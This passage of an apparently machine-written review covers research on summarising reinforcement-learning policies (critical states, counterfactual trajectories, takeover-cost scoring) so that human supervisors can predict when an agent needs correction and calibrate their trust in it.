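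The study also compared only one pair of policies, and the differences between another pair might have been harder to see in their summaries. The 840 ratings come from 60 people who imagined what they would do in a still picture, and none of them had to take control of a moving car.

### Noticing what is absent

Spotting a missing state is harder than spotting a wrong action because the viewer has to think of a situation that isn't on the screen. Huang and colleagues call this burden the main drawback of their approach. The viewer must know the task well and correctly guess which other states the agent treats as critical. Knowing the task well is plausible for someone supervising a car but less so for complex tasks.

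Even a viewer who notices that a situation is missing from the critical states can't be sure why. Suppose a car's ten critical states include no red light. The car may not have learned to stop at red lights, the recording may not have contained any, or the clustering may have grouped them with other reasons to brake and picked a more critical state from that group. Only the first explanation is a reason to distrust the car.

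The thesis states the necessary assumptions. Viewers must be told that the agent treats only the states in the summary, and similar ones, as critical. They must also judge similarity by the distance between the internal representations in the agent's network, but they have no access to those distances. Letting viewers search the recording for a red light and look up its importance score would remove much of the guesswork.

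People also fill gaps in a summary with what they expect. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 11 kinds of summary of three Frogger agents. For each agent, 77 participants said where on the screen it needed practice and whether it needed help to improve. No kind of summary gave a correct picture of every agent. One agent had most trouble jumping onto logs at the river, but people believed it needed practice everywhere. Summaries of only unfavourable or uncertain moments made people underestimate the best agent, and summaries of only favourable moments also misled them. Summaries that paired opposite extremes, such as common and rare situations, usually worked better.

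Participants in that study may have assumed that the agent generally behaves as it did in the clips, and the paper suggests adding performance figures. Teaching methods may also help. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, had people correct deliberately wrong demonstrations and explain their reasoning, and found signs that they remembered a robot's policy better over time.

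### Odd critical states in a good agent

Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs very well, at least in its training environment, but has some critical states that make no sense. They suspect people shouldn't, because the policy probably doesn't understand the task and will fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

An odd critical state is a reasonable ground for doubting an agent, but it can also come from the method that selected it. The cutoff may always select some states, or the method may use a wrong value for an action that the agent never takes. Neither problem makes the agent behave worse. The viewer may also misjudge the state, especially when the agent plays the game better than they do.

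A simulator can help to tell these explanations apart. If random actions in the odd state barely lower the agent's total reward, the score is wrong, and the designers should check whether the agent's behaviour is affected. If they lower it a lot, the state is critical for this agent. The viewer may have overlooked a danger, or the agent may be unable to recover from a situation that a better driver would find easy. Testing the agent in new situations similar to the odd one would directly address Huang and colleagues' concern.

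### When people actually step in

Evidence from people supervising a simulated robot arm goes against the three cases' assumption that people take control because of the state they are looking at. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded when eight people took over during training on three manipulation tasks, about 200,000 time steps in all. It then trained a reference policy and used that policy's Q-values to judge how good the robot's actions had been.

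The robot's action was about as close in value to the best available action in states where people took over as in states where they didn't. People took over when the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps. Their corrections were often worse than what the reference policy would have done.

This pattern suits tasks in which a failed grasp mostly wastes time, but anyone who supervises a car in the same way will react too late, because a car behind a braking vehicle makes normal progress until the last moment. The eight people were also helping to train the robot and had no summary of its critical states. Summaries are useful at run time only if people can recall them quickly enough to act before anything visibly goes wrong. Huang and colleagues' studies did not test this, because people had a still picture and time to think.

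### An agent in an unfamiliar place

A summary built from recordings can show only situations the agent has met. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when the agent later starts somewhere else. The agent learned to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. It usually failed when it started in another. From its usual room it reached the goal along much the same path every time, so no choice of clips from those recordings could have shown the failure.

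Their remedy is to move the agent before recording it:

1. Let the agent play from its usual starting point and pause it at a random moment.
2. Have a second policy steer it for a fixed number of steps to a place it doesn't normally visit.
3. Return control to the agent and record what it does from there.

The second policy uses only ordinary moves, so the agent can only end up in reachable states. Each participant saw ten recordings of one kind: random ones from the usual starting room, ones containing the ten lowest-entropy states, or ones made with the new procedure. They then saw the agent in a new starting position and picked which of three videos showed its actual behaviour.

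| Recordings | Correct choices (10 people each) |
|---|---|
| Random | 4% |
| Lowest entropy | 15% |
| Moved to new places | 36% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the people who saw the new recordings hardly did better than chance, but those in the other two groups did much worse. One of the two wrong videos always showed an agent succeeding, and people who had watched ten successes probably expected another. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

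In a second task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting position. The three groups were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, and the differences were not significant. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "fail" would have been right 75% of the time.

The study is a hard test for critical states because its agent learned with A2C. A2C is not a maximum-entropy method in Huang and colleagues' sense, so low entropy did not reliably indicate high stakes. A better score for choosing states would not have helped much, though, because the recordings never included the new room. *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper by members of both groups, recommends critical states when there are many possible situations and exploratory states when conditions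 change after training.

### Summaries for a person who can take over

Taking control from an agent has drawbacks, such as demanding a driver's attention or delaying a factory. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) represents these drawbacks as a cost *c*. At any moment, a person can stop the agent and act in its place for a fixed number of steps, at cost *c*. Taking over is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than *c*.

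The driving example shows how this differs from the best-worst gap. Suppose taking over for one second carries a penalty of 5 and the person always chooses the best action.

| Situation | What the agent would do | Return without takeover | Return with takeover | Net benefit | Best-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | Brake | 1.71 | 1.71 | −5 | 101.71 |
| Car ahead brakes | Hold speed | −89 | 1.71 | 85.71 | 101.71 |
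| Open road | Brake | 1.71 | 2.71 | −4 | 1 |

The gap is the same whether or not the agent needs help. It identifies situations where a takeover could matter, but the person has to judge the agent's action from the clip. On the open road the agent makes a mistake, but correcting it isn't worth a takeover. Menkes and colleagues make the same point about a car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Such behaviour may be common in the recordings, but a driver deciding when to intervene doesn't need to know about it.

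They propose three ways to score a whole summary instead of single states. Two use networks that learn Q-values from the summary alone. One score measures how far these values are from those learned from all the recordings, and the other how much uncertainty about the values remains. The third trains a classifier to predict the agent's actions from the states in a summary *S*, and tests it on a set *D* of states and actions from other recordings:

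$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log P_S(a|s)$$

A summary scores high if someone who has seen only that summary could predict what the agent does elsewhere. There are too many possible sets of clips to try every one, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines parts of good summaries into new ones.

Menkes and colleagues tested the third score with 160 people and a simulated highway driver. The car drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only slowed down. Participants watched a summary of five episodes with either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. Those who saw the high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

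The result supports choosing summaries to suit the decision at hand, but the comparison was with deliberately poor summaries, not with critical states or random clips. The score also gives every recorded state equal weight, including the open road that Menkes and colleagues call uninformative, and it leaves out the drawbacks of taking over. In a pilot study, participants who saw a collision in a summary tended to match it to other scenes with collisions, whatever the car's speed or lane changes. A summary of near-disasters may therefore draw attention away from an everyday fault that a person could easily correct.

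The grid-world study *Assessing Policy Updates* tested trust by having most of its 280 participants decide whether to accept an updated policy after each of five rounds of corrections. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most. This group recognised 72.7% of the updates that made the agent worse overall, compared with 42.0% for people who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected.

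At the end, participants chose whether to play a round that determined their bonus or let the agent play it. People who had seen the boards with the largest differences let the agent play more often than people who had seen random boards (p = 0.02), but comparisons with the other two groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.068 and 0.078). Among people who had seen the largest-difference boards, those who let the agent play also had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006), so their trust depended on how good the agent was, as calibrated trust requires. This pattern did not appear in the other groups.
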